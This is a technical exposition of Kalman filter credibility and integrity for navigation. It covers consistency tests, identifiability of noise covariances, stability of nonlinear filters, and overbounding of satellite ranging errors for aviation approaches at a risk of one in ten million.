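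The theorem requires all three assumptions to err on the safe side. Overestimating R does not compensate for underestimating Q. Suppose the true Q and R are both 1, but the filter assumes Q = 0.1 and R = 1. It reports a variance of 0.27, but the actual variance is 1.30. Raising the assumed R to 4 as a precaution lowers the gain further, and the actual variance rises to 2.77 while the reported variance rises only to 0.58. The theorem also assumes that F and H are correct and that the noise is uncorrelated over time.

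### Bias and correlated noise

A constant sensor bias shifts the estimate by the same amount, as with the altimeter in the first section. If the sensor reads 2 m too high, the random-walk filter's estimate is also 2 m too high on average, but its reported standard deviation stays at 0.79 m.

Correlated noise is a milder version of the same problem. The filter treats successive errors as independent, but if their correlation is 0.9 and one reading is 1 m too high, the next will be 0.9 m too high on average. The table shows the effects on the random-walk filter, whose reported variance is 0.618 m² in every row.

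| What the model gets wrong | Actual mean squared error | Probability of an error above 4.19 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 m² | 1 in 10 million |
| Measurement variance is 4, not 1 | 1.96 m² | 1 in 360 |
| Successive sensor errors have correlation 0.9 | 1.09 m² | 1 in 17,000 |
| Sensor has a constant 2 m bias | 4.62 m² | 1 in 375 |

Correlation has relatively little effect here because the filter quickly reduces the weight of old readings. But when a filter estimates a constant by averaging over a long period, a correlation of 0.9 makes the actual variance 19 times the reported variance.

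Nishimura examined correlated noise in Doppler tracking of spacecraft. The speed estimate was fairly insensitive to the assumed correlation time of the measurement noise, because successive errors were only weakly correlated. The correlation time was 30 seconds and readings came a minute apart, which gave a correlation of 0.14. The estimate was considerably more sensitive when the random accelerations had a correlation time of 1,000 seconds.

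Engineers can often repair the model by adding the correlated error to the state and giving it an equation for how it decays. Hagar reports that Ingram represented random accelerations of the Apollo spacecraft this way. Engineers must then choose the decay rate, and a wrong choice again makes the covariance unreliable.

### Tests on errors and innovations

Two standard tests compare a filter's reported uncertainty with data. The normalized estimation error squared, or NEES, divides the squared error by its reported variance. The normalized innovation squared, or NIS, does the same for the innovation, using the matrix S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R that the filter already computes. For vectors,

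NEES = (x̂ − x)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x̂ − x)

NIS = (y − H x̂⁻)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − H x̂⁻)

If the linear Gaussian model is correct, NEES and NIS follow chi-square distributions. NEES has one degree of freedom per state component, NIS has one per measurement component, and the mean of each equals its number of degrees of freedom. Engineers usually average many values. With one degree of freedom, 5% of individual values exceed 3.84, and the average of 100 independent values should lie between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests.

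NEES requires the true state. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that this restricts NEES to simulations and trials with an accurate reference, whereas NIS can be computed in flight. Successive NEES values from one flight are also dependent, because each error carries over part of the previous one, so engineers average NEES over separate runs. A correct filter's innovations are independent, so NIS can use consecutive readings.

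Both tests detect the filter with the wrong measurement variance. Its NEES averages 3.17 and its NIS averages 2.66, both far above 1.30. With the 2 m bias, NEES averages 7.5, but NIS averages exactly 1. The predictions and readings are both 2 m too high, so the bias cancels in the innovation. Once the filter has settled, no test on this sensor's innovations can detect the bias, though a second sensor without the same bias could reveal it.

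NIS can also fail to reveal wrong noise settings. Suppose the true Q and R are both 1, but the filter uses Q = 0.156 and R = 3.11. Its average NIS is again 1, because the oversized R offsets the undersized Q in the innovation variance. Its actual error variance is 1.89, three times the reported 0.62. The wrong settings can be detected from the correlation between successive innovations, which is 0.54 instead of the zero expected from a correct filter.

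Testing only for correlation isn't enough either. With Q = R = 100, the gain is still 0.618 and the innovations are still uncorrelated, but the reported variance is a hundred times too large. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) notes that the gain can be correct even when Q and R are far from their true values. Engineers therefore need to check both the size and the correlation of the innovations.

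Tracking systems commonly discard any measurement whose NIS exceeds a threshold, a practice called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that gating lowers the average NIS of the accepted measurements even when the model is perfect. For one measured quantity and a gate that accepts 95% of good readings, the average is 0.76 rather than 1. An automatic tuner that aims for 1 would therefore reduce R, which tightens the gate and rejects more good readings. The paper derives a correction factor that kept the estimated R close to its true value in a tracking simulation. Choosing the nearest of several accepted measurements lowers the average further.

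Even without gating, passing these tests reveals little about rare errors. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and their actual variance is 1.30 times the reported one. The average of 100 NEES values will still fall inside the acceptance range about half the time, but an error beyond 5.33 reported standard deviations is about 30 times as likely as the reported variance implies. If the errors aren't Gaussian, the actual and implied probabilities can differ much more. A fault that corrupts one reading in 10,000 will be absent from a test of 1,000 readings nine times out of ten. Yan and colleagues accordingly separate credibility, which is whether the evidence supports a reported uncertainty, from integrity, which concerns the risk of a dangerous error without a warning.

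### Can the data reveal Q and R?

If the innovations show that Q or R is wrong, they might also reveal the correct values, as they do in the random-walk example. The difference between successive readings is one step of drift plus the new sensor error minus the old one, so its variance is Q_true + 2R_true, and the covariance between consecutive differences is −R_true. If a long record gives a variance of 9 and a covariance of −4, then R_true is 4 and Q_true is 1.

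A short record gives only rough estimates. With 1,000 readings, the standard error is about 0.36 for R_true and 0.41 for Q_true, so the estimate of Q_true could easily be off by 40%.

For some systems, Q and R cannot be determined even from unlimited data. Odelson and colleagues found a counterexample to Mehra's 1970 claim that observability and controllability were the conditions for recovering them. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* (Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition. It combines successive innovations so that the influence of old errors cancels, as in the differences above. The covariances of the combined series give linear equations in the unknown entries of Q and R. These equations have a unique solution exactly when the rank of their coefficient matrix equals the number of unknowns.

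Odelson's system has three components, and each keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. The first also feeds into the second, and sensors measure only the second and third. Q and R have nine unknown entries in total, six in Q and three in R, but Zhang and colleagues find that the rank is only eight.

Some errors in Q cannot be detected from the measurements. Suppose that the true Q and R are identity matrices, so every noise variance is 1 and every covariance is 0, but the filter uses a Q that differs only in its first variance, which is 0.81, its second variance, which is 2, and the covariance between them, which is 0.9. Every statistic of the measurements is the same under both versions of Q, and so is the filter's gain. But the reported variance of the first component's prediction falls from 2.39, which is correct, to 1.39. The filter with the wrong Q would pass any test on its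 innovations, however long the record, and a limit meant to fail once in ten million predictions of that component would fail about once in 20,000.

The ambiguity disappears if engineers assume that Q is diagonal, meaning that the disturbances to different components are uncorrelated. This assumption, which Zhang and colleagues consider typical, leaves only six unknowns, but engineers cannot use the innovations to confirm it.

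Unknown inputs, such as a tracked aircraft's manoeuvres, make Q and R even harder to recover. *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs* (Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues, 2022) derives conditions for recovering both in that case, and separate conditions for recovering one when the other is known. All of these results assume that F and H are known. A later section covers learning the dynamics from data.

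### Worst-case filters

H-infinity and set-membership filters avoid noise distributions altogether and prove bounds that hold for every disturbance within a stated class.

An H-infinity filter limits how much the disturbances can be amplified. In the scalar case it guarantees that

Σ (estimation error)² ≤ γ² [ (initial error)²/P₀ + Σ w²/Q + Σ v²/R ]

The sums run over the whole period, and w and v are the actual disturbances, which may be biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary. P₀, Q and R are now weights that the designer chooses, and γ is the guaranteed limit on amplification. The designer looks for a filter that achieves a small γ, but no filter can achieve a γ below a certain value.

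In the random-walk example with both weights equal to 1 and no initial error, the Kalman filter achieves γ² = 1.38. The smallest attainable value is 1, which requires a gain of 1, so that each estimate equals the latest reading. Against white noise, this estimate has an error variance of 1, compared with 0.618 for the Kalman filter, so its typical error is 27% larger. A gain of 0.76 gives γ² = 1.1 and a variance of 0.67, which is a good compromise if the noise model is doubtful.

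However, the guarantee is of little use for checking an alert limit, because it covers the sum of the squared errors and not each error separately. Suppose the sensor's errors have a root-mean-square value of 1 m over an hour of readings taken once a second, so that their squares add up to 3,600 m². With γ² = 1 and a gain of 1, the inequality would allow an error of 60 m at a single reading if the errors at all the others were zero. Turning the guarantee into metres also requires a limit on the total size of the disturbances, which the designer must get from somewhere else.

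A set-membership filter bounds each error directly. It needs hard limits on the drift and the sensor error, and it keeps every state value that is consistent with those limits and the readings. Suppose both limits are 3 m and the first reading is 0, so the true position lies between −3 and 3 m. After one step of drift, it lies between −6 and 6 m. A second reading of 5 m places it between 2 and 8 m, so only positions from 2 to 6 m remain possible. Taking the midpoint, 4 m, as the estimate gives an error of at most 2 m.

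In this example, the midpoint's error can never exceed 3 m, because the set always fits within 3 m of the latest reading. The Kalman filter's worst-case error under the same limits was 4.9 m. If the second reading had been 10 m instead, no position would have satisfied both conditions, which would prove that at least one limit had been broken. But finding a position that satisfies both does not prove that the limits held, because a sensor error of 4 m can leave a plausible-looking set that excludes the true position.

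When the state has several components, the exact set can become a complicated many-sided shape. Practical filters enclose it in a simpler shape, such as an ellipsoid or a box, which keeps the guarantee but loosens the bound.

Choosing the limits is the harder problem. If the sensor error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, it will exceed a limit of 3 m about ten times an hour at one reading per second. A larger limit is safer but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the sensor measures a constant quantity 100 times and the limit is 6 m. The set will typically extend about 3.5 m either side of its midpoint, whereas a Kalman filter's bound at a probability of 10⁻⁷ is 0.53 m. But if the sensor also has an unmodelled bias of 1 m, the Kalman filter's estimate will be wrong by about 1 m, which is outside its bound, while the wider set will almost certainly still contain the true value.

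## Do the guarantees survive nonlinear motion and sensing?

Nonlinear motion and sensing weaken most of the guarantees and remove some. The extended Kalman filter is not optimal, and its computed covariance can be far too small even when the model, Q and R are correct. Its error provably stays bounded if the initial estimate is close enough to the truth, but for one aircraft attitude filter that meant within a thousandth of a degree. Invariant filters recover much of the linear theory for a special class of systems. Particle filters converge to the exact posterior, but too slowly to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷.

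### Linearising around an estimate

Distances and angles are nonlinear functions of position, so nearly every navigation or tracking problem is nonlinear. How much this matters depends on the geometry. If an aircraft's estimated position is wrong by 1 km, perpendicular to the line to a GPS satellite 20,000 km away, a linear approximation gets the range wrong by only 2.5 cm. For a ground beacon 1 km away, a perpendicular error of just 100 m makes the range wrong by 5 m.

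The model is now

x(next) = f(x) + w

y = h(x) + v

where f and h are curved functions. The extended Kalman filter uses f and h themselves to predict the state and the measurement. For the gain and the covariance it still needs matrices, so it takes F and H to be the slopes of f and h at its own current estimate.

Suppose an aircraft flies along a known straight track that passes 1,000 m above a ranging beacon. It is 300 m past the beacon, so the true range is 1,044 m, and the receiver measures this exactly. The filter assumes standard deviations of 5 m for the ranging error and 300 m for the position error. The table shows one update from each of three starting estimates, all within one standard deviation of the truth.

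| Estimated distance past beacon | Gain | New estimate | Actual error | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 5.1 | 323 m | 23 m | 25 m |
| 10 m | 26.5 | 1,174 m | 874 m | 257 m |
| 0 m | 0 | 0 m | 300 m | 300 m |

The first update works well. In the second, the filter calculates that the range changes by only 1 cm per metre of travel, so it attributes the 44 m innovation to an enormous position error. The range changes faster farther from the beacon, so the filter overshoots. Its error triples while its reported uncertainty falls. In the third update, the slope is exactly zero, so the reading has no effect on the estimate.

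A linear filter would have used the same gain in all three cases. Here the gain and covariance depend on the estimate, and therefore on the noise in earlier measurements, so engineers cannot calculate them before take-off. The theorems about the Riccati equation no longer apply. *The invariant extended Kalman filter as a stable observer* (Barrau and Bonnabel, 2014) explains that a bad estimate produces a bad gain, which can make the next estimate worse, and the filter may diverge.

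### The local stability theorem

The best-known guarantee for the extended filter comes from Reif, Günther and colleagues (1999), in *Stochastic stability of the discrete-time extended Kalman filter*. It has six premises:

- F is invertible at every step, and neither F nor H ever exceeds a fixed size.
- The filter's covariance P always stays between two fixed positive limits.
- The Q and R that the filter assumes never fall below fixed positive limits.
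- For errors up to some stated size, the error of the straight-line approximation is at most a constant κ times the square of the estimation error.
- The initial estimation error is smaller than some limit ε.
- The covariances of the true noise are smaller than some limit δ.

If all six hold, the estimation error e after k steps satisfies

E‖e_k‖² ≤ η ‖e_0‖² ϑᵏ + ν

where E denotes the average over the noise, ϑ is less than 1, and η and ν are constants. In words, the effect of the initial error dies out geometrically and leaves a bounded mean squared error. This is an average bound, so by itself it gives only a Chebyshev-type limit on large errors.

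The premise about the covariance P is awkward because the filter computes P from its own estimates, which may be wrong. Anyone proving that the filter behaves well must first assume that P does. Karvonen and Särkkä (2016), in *Fourier–Hermite Series for Stochastic Stability Analysis of Non-Linear Kalman Filters*, object that engineers can rarely verify the premises, and in practice only after running the filter. *On stability of a class of filters for non-linear stochastic systems* (2018) derives error bounds that engineers can calculate beforehand, but it requires strong assumptions about the system.

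The guarantee also fails if the error exceeds the stated limit at any instant, as *Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (2022) notes. Because Gaussian noise has no maximum, a large disturbance will eventually push the error past that limit. Karvonen and Särkkä also correct the common claim that the theorem's central lemma keeps the error bounded on almost every individual run.

### How small is the provable region?

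Reif and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated oscillator with two variables, one of which a sensor measures. The theorem allowed an initial error of at most 0.005 for a filter whose initial estimate of each variable was 0.5, according to Rhudy's *Sensitivity and stability analysis of nonlinear Kalman filters* (2013). The filter stayed stable for much larger errors. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) reports that Reif and colleagues considered the bound only of theoretical interest.

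Rhudy then applied the theorem to a real problem, estimating the roll, pitch and yaw of a small research aircraft from GPS and inertial sensors. He took the limits on P from 23 recorded flights. The theorem required an initial error below 8.1 × 10⁻¹² radians, which no instrument could achieve.

Most of this gap comes from using worst-case constants. The proof tracks the squared error weighted by P⁻¹. In a linear system without noise, this would shrink by at least a fraction α per step, but the straight-line approximation adds a term proportional to κ times the cube of the error. The error is therefore guaranteed to shrink only while it is below some multiple of α/κ. Rhudy's worst-case values were α = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and κ = 8.7, so α/κ is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and other constants in the proof reduce the limit further. With that α, the filter would need 1.9 million steps to halve its weighted squared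 error. A real filter converges much faster, but the proof assumes that the worst values of F, H and P all occur together at every step. The upper limit on P, for example, often comes from a deliberately large initial covariance that the filter uses only briefly.

Rhudy sought looser conditions by calculating α more carefully, setting separate limits for the two kinds of noise, and estimating the approximation error from many combinations of true and estimated attitude. The permitted initial error rose more than a million-fold, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ radians, or 0.0007°. The standard deviation of the GPS velocity noise still had to be below 0.25 mm/s, and Rhudy concluded that the conditions remained too strict for practical use. Even these limits may be too loose, because the calculation of α appears to use the smallest value of P where a worst-case bound needs the largest.

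Other theorems avoid some of these premises by restricting the system. *On the Stability and the Exponential Concentration of Extended Kalman-Bucy filters* (2016) proves that the effect of a wrong initial estimate on a continuous-time extended filter fades if the system itself returns to equilibrium quickly enough. A temperature inside an engine could meet this condition, but an aircraft's position does not because it has no equilibrium.

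*Convergence of the extended Kalman filter with small and state-dependent noise* (2025) proves that the initial error decays exponentially when f and h have bounded slopes and the noise is small enough, among other technical conditions. Bounded slopes are a reasonable requirement for range measurements, whose slope never exceeds 1. *On the Convergence of the Extended Kalman Filter on Stiefel Manifolds* (2025) covers quantities such as orientations, which lie on a curved surface, and proves convergence to the true state if that state eventually stops changing. This condition holds for a parked aircraft but not for a manoeuvring one. *An Exponentially stable Extended Kalman Filter with Estimate dependent Process noise Covariance* (2026) proves a mean-square bound for a filter that recalculates Q from its own estimate, but applies it to chemical reaction networks.

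All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a filter that violates them may still work well. Rhudy's tiny region is therefore a poor guide to when his filter would fail.

### False observability

The extended filter can also become overconfident without diverging. The standard example is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a vehicle maps nearby landmarks while using them to work out its own position. Rotating the vehicle and the whole map together leaves every measurement unchanged, so the measurements contain no information about absolute heading. The filter's computed heading uncertainty can still shrink as it processes them.

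Suppose a hovering drone knows its position but not its heading, and sees a landmark whose position it also does not know. The bearing of the landmark relative to the drone's nose is the landmark's true direction minus the drone's heading. After linearisation, the filter treats a small change in bearing as

b = s/r̂ − θ

where s is the sideways error in the landmark's position, θ is the heading error and r̂ is the estimated range. If r̂ is 80 m at the first bearing, and a range measurement then corrects it to 100 m before the second, the filter has

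b₁ = s/80 − θ

b₂ = s/100 − θ

These are two different equations in two unknowns, so the filter can solve for both. Combining them gives 80b₁ − 100b₂ = 20θ. If each bearing has an error of 0.1°, the filter calculates a heading error of about 0.64°, although the bearings contain no information about the heading. If it had used the same r̂ both times, the equations would have been identical and the heading would have stayed unknown.

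If a drone navigating without GPS has a heading error of 5°, it will be 870 m off to one side after flying 10 km, but its reported heading uncertainty accounts for only 112 m.

Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis proved in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* that this happens in general. When the filter linearises around its latest estimates, the linearised model has more observable directions than the real system. *Affine EKF* (2024) credits the discovery of the problem to Julier and Uhlmann, who found that the filter underestimates its covariance whether the vehicle moves or stands still. Later simulations by Bailey and colleagues showed that reducing the linearisation error, by iterating the update or using an unscented filter, does not prevent this. The same mismatch in observability affects navigation that combines cameras with inertial sensors.

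A more accurate approximation is therefore not enough. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) attributes the problem to how the filter defines error, as the true state minus the estimate. Rotating the vehicle and map together changes this error by an amount that depends on their positions, so the unobservable direction appears to change whenever the estimate does. A different definition of error can keep this direction fixed.

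### Invariant filters

Barrau and Bonnabel illustrate the choice of error variable with a car whose speed and turn rate are known. Suppose the car moves at 20 m/s and its estimated heading is wrong by 10°. The position error grows mainly north–south if the car drives east, and mainly east–west if it drives north. An equation for the error in map coordinates must therefore include the true heading, which the filter doesn't have. Measured relative to the car, however, the error grows at 3.5 m/s sideways and 0.3 m/s lengthwise in both cases.

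With a further change of variables, the error even follows an exactly linear equation:

dξ₁/dt = 0

dξ₂/dt = ω ξ₃

dξ₃/dt = u ξ₁ − ω ξ₂

Here ξ₁ is the heading error in radians, and ξ₂ and ξ₃ describe the position error along a curve instead of a straight line. For example, if two cars leave the same point at right angles and drive straight for 10 seconds at 20 m/s, they end up 283 m apart, but the equation gives ξ₃ = 314 m, the length of the circular arc between them. The equation is exact for an error of any size, whereas the extended filter's linear equation holds only for small errors.

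This works for systems whose states form a Lie group, meaning roughly a smooth family of transformations, such as rotations and shifts, that one can combine and reverse. The motion must also satisfy

f(ab) = f(a) b + a f(b) − a f(I) b

for all states a and b, where f now gives the rate of change of the state and I is the transformation that changes nothing. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* calls such systems group-affine. For ordinary vectors, where combining means adding, the condition becomes f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0), which describes a linear system with a constant input.

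The invariant extended Kalman filter uses this error in place of the usual one. Barrau and Bonnabel prove that the filter converges from any sufficiently small initial error if the linearised system satisfies the Deyst–Price stability conditions along the *true* trajectory. The measurements must also have a suitable form, as GPS positions and observations of known landmarks do. This result is a major improvement on assuming good behaviour along the estimated trajectory, because engineers can often check in advance that a realistic flight with enough sensors meets the stability conditions. The permitted initial error also doesn't depend on when the filter starts.

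One of their examples is an uncrewed aircraft that navigates with accelerometers, gyroscopes, and ranges and bearings to known landmarks. In simulation, the ordinary extended Kalman filter diverged when it was tuned to weight the inertial sensors much more heavily than the landmark measurements. The invariant filter converged with the same tuning.

*An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) proves that rotations and shifts of the whole map are always unobservable in the invariant filter's linearised model. The filter therefore avoids the false heading information in the drone example.

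The guarantee is still local, and the theorem proves that a safe range of initial errors exists but does not give its size. It also assumes no noise. Barrau and Bonnabel say that in this setting P cannot be rigorously interpreted as an error covariance, so the theorem gives no probability that the error will exceed an alert limit. Real inertial filters usually also estimate gyroscope and accelerometer biases, and when these are added to the state in the usual way, the linear equation no longer holds exactly.

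### Unscented and particle filters

The unscented Kalman filter uses sample points instead of slopes. For a state with l components, it chooses 2l + 1 points that match its current mean and covariance, passes each through f or h, and calculates a new mean and covariance from the results.

In the beacon example with an estimate of 10 m, a common choice of points is 10 m, 530 m and −510 m. The filter then predicts an average range of 1,042 m, close to the reading of 1,044 m. It moves its estimate by less than half a metre and still reports a standard deviation of 300 m. This is much safer than the extended filter's jump to 1,174 m, but it makes almost no use of the reading. The reading shows that the aircraft is about 300 m to one side of the beacon or the other, and a single mean and covariance cannot represent these two separate possibilities.

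The unscented filter's guarantees are no stronger. Karvonen and Särkkä describe earlier stability results for it as qualitative, because they show how the choice of noise covariances affects stability but give no error bound. The extended and unscented filters performed about equally well on Rhudy's attitude problem, where the nonlinearity is mild.

A particle filter can represent both possibilities. It moves many sample states, called particles, according to the motion model with random noise, and weights each by the likelihood of the new measurement given that state. It then resamples, copying heavily weighted particles and dropping light ones. In the beacon example, the surviving particles form two clusters, near +300 m and −300 m, until later measurements rule one out.

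With N particles, the typical error in an estimated probability is at most C/√N, so halving the error requires four times as many particles. C may grow with time, but it stays bounded if the influence of past states fades fast enough. A standard sufficient condition is that the probability density of moving between any two states in a fixed number of steps lies between two positive limits, and that the likelihoods do too. Aircraft motion over an unbounded region doesn't satisfy this, although weaker conditions can sometimes replace it. The filter can fail when it estimates a constant sensor bias, because resampling discards some of the original bias values and never creates new ones. Eventually every particle has the same value, whether or not it is right.

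The number of particles a filter needs can also grow exponentially with the number of measured components. In the altitude example from the first section, the prior standard deviation is 10 m and the sensor standard deviation is 5 m. If the reading equals its prediction, N weighted particles are equivalent to about 0.6N equally weighted ones. With 15 such independent components, the fraction falls from 0.6 to 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05%, so the filter needs about 210,000 particles to match 100 equally weighted ones. With 30 components it needs about 450 million. Designers can reduce the number by using a Kalman filter for the linear components and particles only for the rest.

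Estimating small probabilities requires even more particles. If the particles were independent draws from the exact posterior, a filter would still need 30 million for a 95% chance that at least one falls in an event of probability 10⁻⁷. Estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% would take a billion particles at every update.

### A risk bound for satellite and camera navigation

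In *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion*, Mohanty, Gupta and Gao (2021) tried to get an integrity guarantee from far fewer particles. Their filter combined satellite ranges with camera images matched against a database of street photographs. They tested it on data from a 2.3 km drive through Frankfurt, adding faults to between two and nine of the 12 satellite measurements and degrading some of the images. In one set of tests, adding the camera cut the root-mean-square position error from 17–27 m to 6–11 m.

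The filter used 120 particles, so with equal weights the smallest nonzero probability it could represent was 0.8%. To get an upper bound on the risk of exceeding the alert limit, Mohanty and colleagues generated 10 versions of the posterior by varying the measured motion, averaged the risk over them, and added a margin from statistical learning theory for the variations they had not sampled. They compared this bound with a reference risk calculated from the car's true position.

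The bound was supposed to be at least as large as the reference risk, but with an alert limit of 8 m it fell short in 0 to 11% of cases, depending on the faults, and with a limit of 16 m in 0 to 7%. Mohanty and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden jumps in risk that their samples missed. The performance requirement was also only a 90% probability that the position lay within the alert limit, which permits a risk of 10%, a million times larger than 10⁻⁷.

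The formula for the margin has a weakness of its own. With M sampled versions, it uses

ε = [D + ln((M + 1)/δ)] / M

where D measures how far the current position distribution has moved from the previous one, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. If the average sampled risk is q, the exact margin t is the one for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between risks of q and q + t equals ε. Mohanty and colleagues approximate it by

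t ≈ √(2ε q(1 − q))

This is zero whenever q is zero, so the calculated risk bound is also zero if no sampled position lies outside the alert limit. With M = 10, δ = 0.1 and D = 0, the exact margin would be 37%. Reducing it to 10⁻⁷ would take about 200 million sampled versions, even if none produced a position outside the limit.

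## How is a navigation filter's error bounded at one in ten million?

Engineers bound rare navigation errors by replacing the real error distributions with simpler, wider ones and proving that the replacement can only overstate the risk. The proof works well for a position fix computed from a single moment's measurements. A Kalman filter also needs a bound on how errors persist over time. The best available theorem for this limits only the variance, so a bound at one in ten million still requires Gaussian errors. Faults need a separate calculation, which covers only those listed in advance.

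### One approach with a 35 m limit

The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint European and American working group, gives figures for LPV-200, an approach in which satellite guidance brings an aircraft down to 200 feet above the runway. The vertical alert limit is 35 m and the permitted integrity risk is 10⁻⁷ per approach. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with that probability. In the fault-free case, the receiver multiplies the standard deviation of its bounding model by 5.33 to get the protection level, which must stay below the alert limit. The bounding standard deviation must therefore stay below 35/5.33, or about 6.6 m.

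The same approach also requires vertical errors to stay within 4 m 95% of the time and, without faults, within 10 m in all but one case in ten million. For Gaussian errors, these limits require standard deviations of at most 2.04 m and 1.88 m, respectively. A receiver that meets both has a fault-free protection level of at most 10 m, and the other 25 m is available for errors caused by faults.

The time to alert, 6 seconds for this approach, is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the pilot receiving a warning. Yan and colleagues count an excessive error without a timely warning towards the integrity risk only if the system also indicates that its position is usable. A protection level of 40 m would therefore be inconvenient but safe, because the receiver would withdraw the guidance.

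A filter can satisfy an integrity requirement even if its reported uncertainty isn't credible. Suppose a filter reports a standard deviation of 3 m when the true value is 5 m. Its error exceeds the resulting protection level of 16 m about once in 700 cases. But the alert limit of 35 m is seven true standard deviations, so a Gaussian error would practically never reach it. Conversely, a filter that correctly reports 8 m is credible, but its protection level of 43 m exceeds the alert limit and rules out the approach.

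Yan and colleagues point out that a single hazardous event may reveal a fault missing from the model or an unjustified probability, but it may also be one of the rare events that a sound model allows.

### Overbounding a single position fix

A receiver's vertical error is approximately a weighted sum of the errors in its satellite ranges:

e = s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + sₙεₙ

The weights s depend on where the satellites are in the sky. Engineers can study the range errors ε in advance, but they don't know which satellites a particular aircraft will use, so they need a property of the individual errors that guarantees a bound on every weighted sum.

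Checking that each range error exceeds 5.33 of its assumed standard deviations no more than once in ten million times does not guarantee the same bound for an estimate that combines the measurements. Suppose two sensors have an assumed standard deviation of 1 m, but each is always wrong by exactly 5 m, independently up or down with equal probability. Neither error ever exceeds 5.33 m, so both sensors pass the check. The formula for their average gives a protection level of 5.33/√2, or 3.77 m, but the average is wrong by 5 m half the time, when both sensors are wrong in the same direction. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues give a similar counterexample with seven GPS satellites over Toulouse in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*.

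DeCleene introduced a stronger condition to aviation in 2000. A distribution O overbounds the real error X if, for every distance a ≥ 0,

P(O < −a) ≥ P(X < −a) and P(O > a) ≥ P(X > a)

An overbound O has at least as much probability as the real error X beyond every distance from zero, on each side. DeCleene's theorem requires the real errors and their overbounds to be symmetric about zero, with a single peak there, and the errors of different satellites to be independent. Under these conditions, the weighted sum of the overbounds overbounds the weighted sum of the real errors.

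The proof replaces one error at a time. In a sum X + Y, replacing Y with its wider overbound moves probability outwards by equal amounts on both sides of zero. This makes the sum exceed a given limit more often on one side and less often on the other. The increase is at least as large as the decrease, because it involves values of X nearer zero, where X is more likely. Replacing X in the same way completes the proof. Without the single peak, values of X nearer zero might not be more likely, which is why the rule fails for the two sensors above.

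Engineers usually choose Gaussian overbounds because a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. The variance of that sum is the total of s²σ² over the satellites, where s is a satellite's weight and σ is the standard deviation of its range-error overbound. If five satellites have vertical weights of 1.0, 0.6, −0.2, −0.7 and −0.7, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 m overbounds each range error, the vertical standard deviation is 2.31 m and the protection level is 12.3 m.

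A Gaussian that overbounds real errors can need a much larger standard deviation than the errors themselves have. For example, suppose an error has a standard deviation of 1 m 99% of the time and 3 m the other 1%. Its overall standard deviation is only 1.04 m, but a Gaussian must have a standard deviation of 2.5 m to overbound it down to a probability of 10⁻⁷, and 3 m to overbound it everywhere.

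Real errors are also biased and lopsided. Paired overbounding, which Rife and colleagues introduced in 2004, handles this with two distributions. The left bound has at least as much probability below every value as the real error, and the right bound has at least as much above every value. The errors no longer need to be symmetric or have a single peak, but they must still be independent. Replacing an error with its left bound moves some of its probability to lower values, which can only move the sum of the errors lower. Multiplying an error by a negative weight swaps its left and right bounds, so engineers make the two bounds mirror images of each other.

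With two Gaussians centred at −b and +b for each satellite, the protection level becomes

5.33 σ_v + |s₁|b₁ + … + |sₙ|bₙ

where σ_v is the vertical standard deviation. In the five-satellite example, biases of up to 0.75 m add 2.4 m and raise the protection level to 14.7 m. The biases add in full because they could all push in the worst direction.

Paired bounds can be very loose. The left bound must stay to the left of the data even in the right tail, so engineers must shift a wide Gaussian far to the left. A remedy called excess mass lets each bound's total probability slightly exceed one, so that the bound needs to be tight only in its own tail. The excess multiplies as errors are added, but an excess of 5% on each of ten errors raises the multiplier on the standard deviation only from 5.33 to 5.42.

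The far tail remains difficult to bound because there are no data there. Trilles and colleagues describe a method that leaves a small part of each distribution unspecified and assumes the worst about it. With ten error sources and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷, the unspecified part of each must have a probability below 10⁻⁸. Showing this from data alone would take about 300 million independent samples with no exceptions. Engineers therefore rarely use the method and often assume instead that the overbound holds to infinity.

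Independence is another weak point. Trilles and colleagues note that tropospheric delays, reflected signals and orbit calculations can give several satellites related errors.

### Why a filter needs more than this

A Kalman filter combines measurements from many moments. Langel, Joerger and colleagues, in *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk*, write its error after k measurements as

e_k = B₀e₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b_k v_k

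where e₀ is the initial error, each v is a past measurement error, and the filter's gains determine B₀ and the weights b. This is a weighted sum like the one for a position fix, but its terms are not independent. Tropospheric delay changes over hours, so thousands of successive measurements share nearly the same error. Overbounding each measurement error separately then proves nothing about the sum.

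Correlated readings contain less information, but a Kalman filter that assumes the strongest correlation its measurement errors could have can still understate its uncertainty, as Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger show in *Overbounding the effect of uncertain Gauss-Markov noise in Kalman filtering*. In their example, a vehicle moves at constant speed along a line, and the filter receives noisy measurements of its position. Part of the noise is a Gauss–Markov process, a random error whose correlation decays exponentially. The decay's time constant τ lies somewhere between 10 and 100 seconds. The filter assumed 100 seconds, the strongest correlation in that range, while the true value was 50. Compared with the actual error over a million simulated runs, the filter understated its position uncertainty for the first minute and its speed uncertainty throughout.

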